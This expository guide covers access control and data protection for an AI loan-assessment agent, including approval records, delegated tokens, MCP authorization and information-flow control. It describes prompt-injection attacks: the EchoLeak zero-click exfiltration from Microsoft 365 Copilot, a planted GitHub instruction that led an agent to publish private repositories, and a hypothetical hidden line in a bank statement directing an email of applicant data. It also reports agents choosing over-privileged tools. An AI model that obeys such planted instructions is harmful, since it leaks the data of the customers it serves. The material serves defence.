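A lender that rents its model or buys a finished agent is still responsible for the result. Hogan Lovells notes that MAS takes this position, and the US agencies similarly say that model risk management principles still apply when a supplier keeps its code secret. The lender should therefore get evidence on retention, logging and security before it approves access.

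The supplier should show what text it keeps, for how long, who can read it and whether it uses the text to train models. At 1,000 applications a month, a supplier that keeps text for 30 days holds about 1,000 applicants' bank statements at any time. If it keeps text for a year, it holds about 12,000 applicants' statements, and a single breach exposes all of them.

Logs should let the lender work out what the agent did. The OCC framework includes records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The loan agent's log should therefore record the documents it read, the tools it called, the model version and the recommendation. The supplier should produce the log for a sample application before approval, since a promise to provide logs later is hard to test. A log that copies every statement in full can defeat the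 limits on retention. Logging a document's reference number, and keeping the document only in the lender's own system, avoids most of this problem.

Security evidence has to cover everyone who handles the data. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises customers in its *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* to check suppliers' attestations against their own requirements and to include the companies those suppliers rely on. A certificate for the model supplier's data centre gives the lender no evidence about a separate company that converts scanned statements into text. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports similar advice from Alexander Boyd, a lawyer at Polsinelli, who also recommends contract terms on audit rights and notice of incidents and material changes.

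### The access approval record

An access approval record states what the approver agreed to, precisely enough that someone else can tell when the agent exceeds it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks state an agent's boundaries "in terms that can be tested". For example, an engineer can test "reads only the file for the open application" by asking the agent for a different file and checking whether the request fails, but "handles customer data responsibly" is too vague to test.

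The lender's record for the version of the agent that recommends approval or refusal could look like this. The names and figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare complete personal-loan applications with the lender's criteria and give a loan officer a recommendation with reasons |
| Data | The application form, three months of bank statements and the credit report, for the open application only |
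| Permitted actions | Read that file, request one credit report per application, save a recommendation |
| Forbidden actions | Contact outsiders, change an application's status, open other customers' files, assess business loans, rank overdue accounts |
| Limits | Loans of up to $25,000; 60 applications a day |
| Conditions | An officer reads the documents and decides, with at least 15 minutes per file; the supplier deletes all text within 24 hours |
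| Evidence seen | Model risk's trial on 200 closed files, with ten errors; security's report on hidden instructions; the supplier's sample log, retention terms and audit report; written opinions from legal and privacy |
| Residual risk | About ten wrong decisions a month, plausibly five to 18, on loans averaging $10,000; a hidden instruction may still corrupt a recommendation |
| Objections | Privacy asked for two months of statements; the chief risk officer, Paul Okafor, chose three and accepted the added privacy risk on 4 January 2027 |
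| Approver | Helen Brandt, head of personal lending, who accepts the remaining residual risk |
| Expiry | Approved 11 January 2027; expires 11 July 2027 |
| Changes that void it | Any new tool, data source, recipient, loan type or supplier; less than 15 minutes per file; more than 18 wrong decisions in a month; a new model version that makes more than 15 errors when model risk repeats the trial |

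The ban on changing an application's status keeps the agent from triggering the overnight offer letters. The daily cap is above the usual 45 to 50 applications per working day, but it stops the agent from going through thousands of files over a weekend. The expiry date ends the agent's access if nobody acts. Without one, the agent would keep its access even if Brandt changed jobs and her successor never read the record.

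Model updates need a more flexible rule. Steptoe notes that validating a system once may not be enough when model updates, prompts or suppliers' modifications change its behaviour. But if every minor update voided the approval, Brandt might be signing a new record every few weeks and would probably stop reading them. The record therefore lets the approval stand if the new version makes no more than 15 errors in the repeated trial. At that rate, and assuming officers still catch four out of five errors, the lender would make about 15 wrong decisions a month, which is within the range Brandt accepted.

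### How approvals go wrong

Many organisations have a committee approve agents, which can bring the right people together but can also leave nobody responsible. If the loan agent wrongly refuses 40 applicants, the lawyer can say she relied on the model risk team, the model risk team can say the business set the limits, and the head of lending can say everyone voted. A committee can advise or block, but one person should sign the approval and be responsible for the agent. To act when something goes wrong, that person also needs the power to turn the agent off and the budget to fix it.

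Another mistake is to ask the security team to accept a business risk, usually because an agent looks like a technical matter. A security manager can explain how a hidden line in a bank statement might corrupt a recommendation, but she has no basis for deciding whether the hours saved are worth the bad loans that result. She takes the blame if the agent leaks data and gains nothing if it succeeds, so she has a reason to refuse useful agents. If managers pressure her into signing, the lender has an approval from someone with no budget to cover the losses.

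Organisations also approve a product after assessing only one use of it. Suppose the lender records "approved: the supplier's document agent". Six months later, the collections team uses the same product to rank overdue accounts, and everyone assumes the approval covers it. Nobody has tested its accuracy on overdue accounts or checked the law on debt collection. Mayer Brown report the OCC's view that a use approved for internal research may need another review before it affects customers or decisions. The OCC adds that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

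The lender doesn't have to repeat the whole review for collections. The supplier's security controls are probably the same for both uses, and its retention terms may be too, so reviewers can reuse the earlier evidence on these if it is still current. They need to review the purpose, data, accuracy and legal requirements again for collections, and get a new signature from whoever is responsible for collections.

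## Giving the agent an identity and limited permissions

Helen Brandt's approval record lists what the loan agent may do. The lender has to turn that list into permissions that software can check, so that unapproved database queries are blocked. How well this works depends on whose identity the agent uses when it connects to another system.

### Three ways to log in

| Arrangement | What the logs show | What an error can reach |
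|---|---|---|
| The agent borrows a loan officer's login | The officer, whether she or the agent acted | Everything the officer can reach |
| The agent has its own account | The agent, but not who asked it to act | Everything the account can reach, whoever asks |
| The agent has its own identity and acts for a named user | Both the agent and the user | Only what the agent and that user may both reach |

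Letting an agent use a person's login is the quickest option to set up, but it usually gives the agent far more access than its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent that connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, with its user's access token. One common type of token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every code repository the user can open. The agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

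Giving the agent a separate account only partly fixes the logs. It also risks the confused deputy problem, because a clerk with few rights can ask the agent to do things the clerk isn't allowed to do. A separate account is reasonable when everyone who uses the agent has the same rights.

For agents that serve people with different rights, the lender needs the combined arrangement. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that agents should never impersonate users, and that a system should check every action against both the agent's identity and the limited authority a user has delegated to it. The combined arrangement takes more work, partly because many older databases accept only one login per request. A log entry with both names shows whom the agent was working for, but it doesn't prove that the user wanted that particular step.

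### Four limits on every action

Under the combined arrangement, the agent may take an action only if it falls within four sets:

allowed actions = agent's ceiling ∩ user's rights ∩ approved purpose ∩ current conditions

The symbol ∩ means that an action must belong to every set. Suppose a loan officer, Dana Ruiz, is using the agent:

- The agent's ceiling is the most it may ever do, whoever asks. Ruiz can change an application's status herself, but the agent can't do it for her, because Brandt's record forbids it.
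- The user's rights are what Ruiz may do without the agent. If she can open only the files assigned to her, the agent can't open a colleague's file for her.
- The approved purpose is assessing personal loans. Ruiz may also have the right to read credit reports on overdue accounts, but she has to fetch those herself.
- Current conditions are facts that change. For example, the application must still be open, and the agent must have handled fewer than 60 that day.

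Purpose is the hardest to check, because software can't determine why someone wants a credit report. The lender has to rely on facts it can look up instead, such as whether the subject of the report has an open personal-loan application assigned to Ruiz. That would stop her from using the agent to look up a neighbour, unless she was handling the neighbour's loan application.

### When nobody is logged in

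Suppose the lender also wants the agent to check new applications overnight and list missing pages. No officer requests this job, so the agent's access can't be limited to the requesting officer's rights. If the lender drops that limit, the agent can open every file its own maximum permissions cover. If the job runs under the login of the engineer who scheduled it, the agent gains that engineer's access to the database.

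A standing delegation should take the place of the user's rights. A named person grants it in advance for one job, and it states which records the agent may open, what it may do with them and when. At the lender, Brandt could let the agent work between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., reading applications that arrived since the last run and saving a list of missing pages. The data owner would have to agree. The delegation should leave out credit reports, since the agent can fetch those when an officer opens the file.

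Ibrahim and Li argue that an agent should act only under a user's delegation. A standing delegation meets that requirement as long as the person who granted it still works at the organization and is still responsible for it, so it needs an expiry date.

### One tool call, step by step

Ruiz opens application 48213 at 10:02 and asks the agent for a recommendation. The agent needs the applicant's credit report.

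1. Request. The model produces a request containing the name of the credit-report tool and a customer number.
2. Token. The host program, which runs the tools for the model, asks the lender's authorization server for a token. The server checks Ruiz's login, the agent's identity and the approval record, then issues a token that lasts five minutes. The host program keeps the token out of the text it sends to the model, so the model can't leak it.
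3. Policy enforcement point. The host program sends the call and the token to the policy enforcement point, which checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for the credit-report service.
4. Arguments. The policy enforcement point looks up who made application 48213 and compares that person's customer number with the one in the request. It also checks that the agent hasn't already fetched a report for this application.
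5. Execution. If everything matches, the policy enforcement point passes the call to the credit-report service, which contacts the credit bureau with the lender's own password. The agent never holds that password.
6. Record. The policy enforcement point logs Ruiz, the agent, the customer number, the token's number and the outcome. It logs blocked calls too.

The fourth step catches errors that a check on the tool alone would miss. If a hidden line in a bank statement leads the model to insert another customer's number, the request still uses a permitted tool and a valid token, but the fourth step rejects it because the number belongs to the wrong person.

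None of this helps if the agent can reach the database another way. If it can also run code on a machine that stores the database password, it can bypass the policy enforcement point. Parkinson and colleagues similarly assume that the agent in their design can act only through the control, and they call this their most demanding assumption. Passwords stored inside tools are a common reason it fails.

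### What the token contains

The lender's token for this call has these fields, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issued by | The lender's authorization server |
| User | Dana Ruiz, loan officer |
| Agent | Loan agent |
| Accepted by | The credit-report service only |
| Permission | Read one credit report |
| Application | 48213 |
| Purpose | Personal-loan assessment |
| Valid | 3 March 2027, 10:02 to 10:07 |
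| Token number | 905512 |

The authorization server signs the token, so a service can detect any change to a field. Someone who stole the token could try to read one applicant's report for up to five minutes, while someone who stole Ruiz's password could open all her files until she changed it.

Most organisations would build this on OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. An extension called token exchange (RFC 8693) can put both names in the token. The host program sends the authorization server the token from Ruiz's login and another that identifies the agent. The server returns a new token with Ruiz as its subject and the agent as its actor. The extension also allows a token that names only Ruiz, which amounts to the agent borrowing her login, so the lender should configure its server to refuse such requests from agents. The server should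 also apply the four limits, because the extension doesn't set how much authority the new token carries.

OAuth usually describes permissions with short labels called scopes. A scope such as "payments:write" would let an agent make any payment. Another extension, rich authorization requests (RFC 9396), lets a program request a more exact permission, such as paying $9,500 into one named account. If the lender ever lets its agent pay out loans, it should require the token to specify both the amount and the account, since an agent whose token specified only the amount could still send the money to a thief. The payment service has to check the actual payment against the token for these limits to have any effect.

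Ibrahim and Li criticise OAuth because a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, even if circumstances change. If the applicant withdraws at 10:04, for example, a token that expires at 10:07 is still valid for three minutes. A short token lifetime limits this gap, and the policy enforcement point can close it by checking whether the application is still open.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

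The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The tool's owner runs an MCP server, and an MCP client in the agent's host program sends it requests. The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, makes authorization optional under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). A supplier can therefore truthfully claim that its product supports MCP even if the product checks no tokens, so the lender has to ask about token checks separately.

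If an MCP server reached over the web uses authorization, it should follow a form of OAuth. When a client calls without a token, the server rejects the request and indicates where to get one. The client then requests a token for that particular server, which must check that the token was issued for it and must not accept or pass on any other. This prevents a credit-report server from forwarding Ruiz's token to the customer database, which might accept it without detecting that a different program had sent it. MCP servers that run as programs on the user's own machine don't follow these rules and instead take their credentials from the machine's settings.

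If a client finds partway through a task that its token doesn't cover what it needs, the server lists the missing scopes and the client can ask for a new token. The specification calls this step-up authorization. A client working for a user should try it, while one working on its own behalf may stop. For the lender's overnight job, stopping is safer because an officer can deal with the file in the morning.

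Step-up authorization can weaken least privilege over a long session. When the client requests new scopes, it also requests its earlier ones to avoid losing permissions it still needs, so its access tends to grow. If the agent works through 40 applications in one session, it may end with every scope that any of them required. The lender can prevent this by starting a new session, with a new token, for each application. The first request can also be too broad, because the client requests all the scopes the server lists as supported if the server doesn't specify which ones a call needs. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, that list is meant to be minimal, but a careless developer might include every scope.

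According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July version also introduced a requirement that clients verify which authorization server sent a response, when the response includes that information, and a ban on reusing one server's client credentials with another. These changes make it harder to trick a client into dealing with an impostor, but they don't determine whether Ruiz may see application 48213. The specification leaves it to whoever builds the authorization server to decide how it works, so the lender still has to write the four limits itself.

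### NIST's project on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may eventually publish instructions for combining these pieces. In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to apply existing identity standards to agents. Besides OAuth and MCP, they listed SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across many systems. The project would initially cover agents inside an organisation but not untrusted agents from outside, such as one a loan applicant sends to negotiate.

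The paper consists mostly of questions, including how to tie an agent's identity to the person who authorises its actions, how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the combined answer.

NIST took comments until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference talk by one of the paper's authors. NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, reports that the centre has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. It has not yet written a draft project description. NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide with examples built in its laboratories, but the guide is probably a long way off. Until it appears, organisations deploying agents have to combine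 the standards themselves.

### Passing authority to another agent

The loan agent might hand the bank statements to a second agent that specialises in reading documents. The second agent should receive only the part of the first agent's authority that its job requires. If A is what the loan agent may do and B is what the document reader may do, then B must lie within A:

B ⊆ A

The loan agent may read the application form, the statements and the credit report, and save a recommendation. The document reader needs only the statements, perhaps for two minutes, and has no reason to pass its authority on. This rule would have prevented the payment in the earlier case where a request hidden in an email reached a finance agent. The original task was read-only, so the finance agent would have received a token that didn't allow payments.

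The authorization server should enforce the reduction in permissions, because models often choose permissions badly. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a test called ClawArena-Team, in which models that directed other agents tended to give them too much access to shared workspaces. It also cites AuthBench, in which coding agents often left out permissions a task needed and included others it didn't need.

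Long delegation chains are harder to manage. Ibrahim and Li point out that each further delegation in OAuth may require another token nested inside the last, which the standard wasn't designed to handle efficiently. The lender can avoid most of this difficulty by allowing only one delegation per task.

Limiting the document reader's permissions also doesn't stop it from influencing the loan agent. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) treats direct communication between two agents as running both ways, because the agent that receives a task can send back text that influences the agent that assigned it. If a statement contains a hidden instruction, the document reader could copy it into its summary, where the loan agent would read it.

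### Permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose the lender has one agent that updates customers' addresses when they write in, and another that posts copies of loan agreements to the address on file. Each permission looks harmless on its own, but a fraudster could send a forged change-of-address letter, wait a day, and ask for a copy of the agreement. The fraudster would then receive the customer's personal details, even though both agents had acted within their permissions.

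Checking each call separately won't catch this, because no single call is wrong. The policy enforcement point must take into account what happened earlier. For example, the lender could refuse to post documents for 14 days after a change of address unless an employee has confirmed the change with the customer. But someone has to foresee the combination to write such a rule. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such accumulated access as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

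Parkinson and colleagues propose a more general rule for a single agent. The component that issues credentials labels each permission according to whether it exposes the agent to untrusted input, gives it access to sensitive data, or lets it send or change things outside. It refuses any permission that would give the session all three labels. The labels stay on the session after the agent gives up a permission, because the agent may still have the text it read. The loan agent's session gets the first two labels as soon as the agent opens a bank statement, so the agent couldn't email anyone for the rest of that session. This would rule out the version that sends offers, unless the owner approved an exception or the lender passed a cleaned-up result to a separate session.

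For groups of agents, Parisel proposes "least autonomy". Least privilege considers what an agent can reach directly. Least autonomy also counts what it might reach through other agents it can influence. The method starts by measuring how far apart two resources are in the organisation:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, where the whole organisation is at depth 0. F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with sensitivity. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, at depth 1. With F at 1.75, the distance between a finance record and an engineering record is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. The distance between two equally sensitive records in one team at depth 3 is about 0.014.

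The method then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads or the two can exchange messages, provided their combined permissions span a large enough distance. Finally, it follows the arrows to find dangerous patterns, such as an agent that can influence whoever approves its requests.

Parisel applied this method to ten invented agents, with a limit of 0.5 on the distance each could span. It flagged two pairs even though all four agents were within the limit. In one pair, one agent wrote the evidence that the other read before deciding on the first agent's request. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would probably have missed this.

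The paper has no data from a real organisation, and its results depend on labels and thresholds that people set by hand. The distance measure also doesn't account for what an agent does to a record, so the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero. The paper's arrows are more useful than its numbers. A lender with five agents could draw the arrows on a whiteboard in an afternoon and look for any agent that supplies the evidence for its own approval.

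### Narrow grants and repeated requests

Narrow permissions limit the damage from an error, but they interrupt the agent whenever a task needs more access. Organisations usually avoid the interruptions by granting too much. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more access than they needed. The agent can instead ask a person each time, but people may approve too readily. Parkinson and colleagues also cite one supplier's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that malicious tools can exploit both approval fatigue and users' tendency to grant too much.

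It would help if agents preferred the weakest tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether they do with ToolPrivBench, a set of tasks in which a less powerful tool is enough. Agents often chose the more powerful tool, and did so more often after a tool failed temporarily. Parkinson and colleagues report that six of the 11 agents tested chose the more powerful tool in more than 30% of the 544 scenarios. Prompt instructions helped only a little after a failure, but further training reduced the problem substantially.

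*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) later tested whether it helps to tell agents how powerful each tool is. It ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions, including one with irrelevant information in the same format. Showing the privilege level cut the selection of overly powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, and the irrelevant information had no such effect. But on most models, the privilege information mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed. The paper concludes that labels can supplement enforcement but can't replace it. The lender may as well add labels, since they take little effort, but it shouldn't give the loan agent a tool that searches all customers' records and rely on a label to discourage its use.

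Another approach is to work out new permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that this is feasible for agents because their tasks arrive as text that software can process. It also points out that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. But the software may still withhold the wrong credentials, and AuthBench suggests that a model shouldn't make the choice alone. The lender's tasks are so alike that it can avoid this problem by writing one set of permissions for assessing a loan and changing only the application number.

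General-purpose agents have more varied tasks. For these, Parkinson and colleagues propose permissions that stretch and then shrink back. The agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each loan of authority uses up a budget that refills slowly. Ignoring a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is:

cost = s × (sum of the weights of the borrowed permissions)

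In their example, reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to the forbidden combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel. It is 1.5 when the agent has one of these and 3 when it has two, and the system always refuses the third. The agent can see the resulting weights and return permissions early.

A short simulation of a coding agent illustrates the idea. An agent that read the code first and borrowed write access only when it was ready used 93 units of its budget and held write access for six minutes. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units. In a simulated prompt injection, the agent gained access to eight private repositories before its budget ran out, but the ban on the forbidden combination stopped it from publishing them. The paper presents the simulation as an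 illustration, not as evidence, with numbers chosen to make the model's behaviour visible. Whether real agents would change their behaviour to save budget is an open question. The simulation also shows why a budget isn't enough for restricted data, since an agent that can send a file out needs only seconds to do it.

The lender can use a simpler version of this. Suppose the loan agent sometimes needs a fourth month of bank statements, which Brandt's record doesn't allow. If it needs one in 5% of applications, staff get about 50 requests a month and can consider each one. At 60%, they would get 600 and would probably start approving them without looking. Before that happens, Brandt should decide whether to add the fourth month to the record. Parkinson and colleagues propose that frequent requests trigger such a review, but they caution that regular use shows only that the agent needs a permission,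 not that it is safe to hold permanently. Here, the lender would have to go back to the privacy reviewer, who thought two months were enough.

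## Protecting restricted data the agent can read

The loan agent's token determines which records it may open, but not what happens to their text afterwards. A bank statement that the agent had permission to open for Dana Ruiz could still end up in a supplier's files, another applicant's assessment or an email to a stranger. The lender therefore also needs controls on the text as the system copies it.

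### Turning data rules into controls

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to collect personal data only for specific purposes and not to reuse it for incompatible ones. It also limits the data to what is necessary for those purposes, a principle called minimisation. If the lender has customers in the EU, the agent shouldn't be able to retrieve loan applicants' statements to choose targets for a marketing campaign. To minimise the data, an ordinary program could replace payees' names with categories such as "rent" and "medical" before the agent reads a statement, since the agent doesn't need to know which clinic the applicant visits.

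HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has a similar rule called the "minimum necessary" standard. Hospitals, insurers and others under the law must make reasonable efforts to use, request and disclose only the health information a task needs. The rule has exceptions, including disclosures to a doctor for treatment. An agent that prepares insurance claims needs dates and treatment codes, but rarely a patient's full notes. The hospital should give it a tool that returns only the fields it needs, because a tool that returns the whole record relies on the model to ignore the rest.

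Inside information is unpublished information about a company that would probably move its share price. An investment bank uses an information barrier to keep its merger advisers from passing such information to its traders, but an agent shared by both groups could leak it. Suppose the agent has read about a planned takeover, and a trader asks it whether to sell the target company's shares. The agent might advise against selling without mentioning the takeover, so a filter that looks for confidential details would miss the leak. The bank needs separate indexes, memories and agents on each side of the barrier, and a compliance officer should approve any information that crosses it.

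Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, and a client can lose that protection by sharing them with outsiders. Whether a model's supplier counts as an outsider may depend on the court and the contract. An organisation should block agents from reading legal folders until its lawyers have settled this question. It should also restrict access to a summary of a privileged memo as tightly as access to the memo itself.

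Confidentiality agreements raise the same problem, because they often specify who may see a document and for what purpose. The organisation can record the permitted recipients and the agreement's end date with each document. Software can then block other recipients and delete the agent's copies when the agreement requires it.

### The French regulator's note on agents

*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), by France's data protection authority (CNIL) and the country's AI and digital council (CIANum), examines the problems agents raise under the GDPR. The note is exploratory and doesn't set definite regulatory expectations, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. Spain's data protection authority had already published an 81-page guide to the subject in February, Alston Privacy reports.

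In one of the French note's examples, a user gives an agent access to email, a calendar and shared documents. The agent can read everything available to answer one question, including material it doesn't strictly need. It may then copy some of that material into its memory or send it to an outside service, possibly without the user knowing.

CNIL and CIANum distinguish an agent's context from its memory. The context holds the instructions and results for one task, and the system deletes it when the task ends, while memory lasts from one task to the next. If a user deletes a sensitive file from a folder she shares with an agent, she may not be able to tell whether the agent's memory still contains details from the file. Several agents with separate memories can also hold conflicting versions of the same fact.

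The note recommends giving each agent its own isolated memory, with a limited size and automatic expiry. It also suggests separate sessions for separate purposes, and a sandbox (an enclosed environment where the agent can reach only the services and data it needs). A sandbox gives less protection if the agent can send information out of it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent allowed to send email can still leak sensitive data in a plausible message.

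The lender can go further than the note and give the loan agent no memory between applications. Each assessment depends on one applicant's documents, so remembering earlier applicants would add little except the risk of mixing them up. It would also make corrections harder, because if an applicant corrected her income, the lender would have to change it in the agent's memory as well as in her file.

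### Where copies of a record go

The table follows one bank statement through the lender's system.

| Where the text goes | What can go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | The index copies the statement without its access rules | Store the permitted readers with each passage and check them at retrieval |
| Prompt | The prompt includes the whole file when the task needs one figure | Use tools that return only the necessary pages or fields |
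| Model supplier | The supplier keeps the text or trains on it | Agree on deletion terms and mask account numbers before sending |
| Memory | One applicant's details affect another's assessment | Keep no memory between applications |
| Sub-agent | The document reader receives the credit report as well | Pass on only the statement, with its restrictions attached |
| Log | Engineers who can't open the file read it in the log | Record the document's reference number |
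| Output | The agent sends an answer to someone who may not see all its sources | Compare the recipients with the restrictions on every source |

To mask an account number, a program replaces it with a stand-in such as "ACCOUNT-1" before sending the text to the supplier, and restores the real number afterwards. The model can still tell that two payments came from the same account. But masking account numbers doesn't make a bank statement anonymous, because a salary, an employer and local shops may be enough to identify someone.

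### Checking permissions before the model sees the text

Agents often find documents through a search index. An indexing program splits a copy of each document into passages and stores them so that software can find the ones closest in meaning to a question. The program can usually read every document, and its copies lack the original access rules unless a developer makes it copy those too. Without those rules, an agent might answer an employee's question with a passage from a colleague's personnel file that the employee isn't allowed to open.

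At the lender, the search should cover only passages that Ruiz may read. Filtering the results afterwards works less well. If the index returns the ten closest passages and a filter removes eight, the agent has only two left, even if the index holds dozens of others that Ruiz may read.

Permissions also change after indexing. If the lender reassigns an application at noon but updates the index at midnight, Ruiz's agent could read the file for another 12 hours. To prevent this, the retrieval software should check the permissions in the original system for each request.

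These checks have to happen before the model receives the text, because no later control can reliably undo the disclosure. Once the model receives the text, the supplier has it and the log may contain it. The model may reveal it despite an instruction to keep it secret, and a filter on the answer can miss a paraphrase. The text can also change the agent's advice without appearing in it, as with the takeover.

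A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work files and email, shows how such a check can fail. Microsoft's customers can label emails as confidential and set data loss prevention rules to stop Copilot from processing them. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reports that Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails anyway in early 2026. The fault affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders but not inboxes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

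TechInformed reports that Microsoft blamed "a code issue". Customers first reported the behaviour on 21 January, and by 20 February the fix had reached most affected environments. Public copies of Microsoft's incident notices don't include the number of affected organisations. People's sent mail and drafts are usually their own, so many of the summaries probably went to employees who could already read the emails. But the assistant still processed text that their employers had tried to keep from it.

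The labels were correct, but the software didn't enforce them in two folders. A separate check just before the text entered the prompt would probably have caught this, if it didn't rely on the faulty code. Giving Copilot no access to the most sensitive mail would have been safer still. A customer could also have found the fault by putting a labelled test email in every folder and regularly asking Copilot to summarise them.

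### EchoLeak

Even a perfect permission check can't stop an agent from leaking documents that its user is allowed to read. The security company Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that let an attacker cause such a leak with a single email. As Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak*, the recipient didn't have to click anything. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections and its protection against dangerous links.

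In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as a familiar kind of attack, in which a planted instruction gets an assistant to collect private data and put it in a web address. When something opens that address, the data goes to the attacker's server. These attacks rely on a combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

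Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but that there was no evidence anyone had exploited it maliciously.

Checking the employee's permissions wouldn't have helped, because she could read both the hostile email and the private files. Parkinson and colleagues' proposed ban on this combination would probably have worked, because once Copilot had read both, its output couldn't have contacted outside servers. Information-flow control is a general way to write such rules.

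### How information-flow control works

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and keeps it with the data as the agent works. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the label as covering both "who may observe this data?" and "what sources influenced this data?" The lender's token covers only whose authority the agent is using. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping these two kinds of record separate and checking both when the agent calls a tool.

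*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules for combining labels. When an agent combines two documents, only people allowed to read both can read the result. If either document is untrusted, the result is untrusted too. "Untrusted" means only that an outsider could have written some of the text, so even an honest applicant's statement gets this label.

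Suppose the lender adds an email tool so that the agent can ask applicants for missing pages. Tom Hale, who submitted application 48213, uploads a bank statement with a hidden line that instructs the agent to email the statement and the credit report to an outside address.

1. Label the statement. The lender's software marks it as untrusted and readable by Ruiz, Lee and Hale.
2. Label the credit report. The software marks it as trusted and readable by Ruiz and Lee.
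3. Combine the labels. The agent reads both documents, so everything it produces afterwards is untrusted and readable only by people on both lists:

   {Ruiz, Lee, Hale} ∩ {Ruiz, Lee} = {Ruiz, Lee}

4. Check trust. The model follows the hidden line and requests an email. The policy enforcement point refuses, because untrusted text may have caused the request and an email has consequences outside the lender.
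5. Check secrecy. The outside address isn't on the list of permitted readers, so the request would fail on this ground too.

The main advantage of the policy enforcement point over a filter is that its decision doesn't depend on how the applicant worded the hidden line, because it doesn't have to identify the line as an attack. The lender could also hold doubtful emails for Ruiz to review, but it should block this one because she has no authority to send a credit report to a stranger.

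The same rules would block a harmless email asking Hale for a missing page, because untrusted text may have caused the request and Hale isn't on the list for the credit report. The rules also don't stop a hidden line that only tells the agent to recommend approval, because the recommendation goes to Ruiz, who is allowed to read everything in it. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default, but they aren't harmless for a lender, so Brandt's record lists a corrupted recommendation as a residual risk.

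### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to let agents complete some of the tasks these rules block. FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next step. It stores the text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. To get information from the text, the planner can query a separate, quarantined model that has no tools.

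The quarantined model can be limited to a yes-or-no answer. At the lender, the planner might have it check whether a page of Hale's statement is missing and, if the answer is yes, send a prewritten letter to the address on his application. The planner should do this before opening the credit report, so that the letter is based only on information Hale is allowed to read. The hidden line could make the quarantined model answer wrongly, but the worst result would be an unnecessary letter or a missing page that goes unnoticed.

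Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 36 injection tasks, in which an attacker has a goal such as sending money to the wrong account. The testers paired user tasks with injection tasks within each environment, which gave 105 pairs for Slack alone, and counted how often the attacker succeeded and how often the agent completed the user's task.

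Without protection, an ordinary agent running on the GPT-4o model carried out 152 attacks. With the information-flow rules switched on, no attack succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The rules therefore provided the security, and the contribution of FIDES was to let the agent do more work under them. These are the shares of user tasks each version completed when nobody was attacking:

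| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

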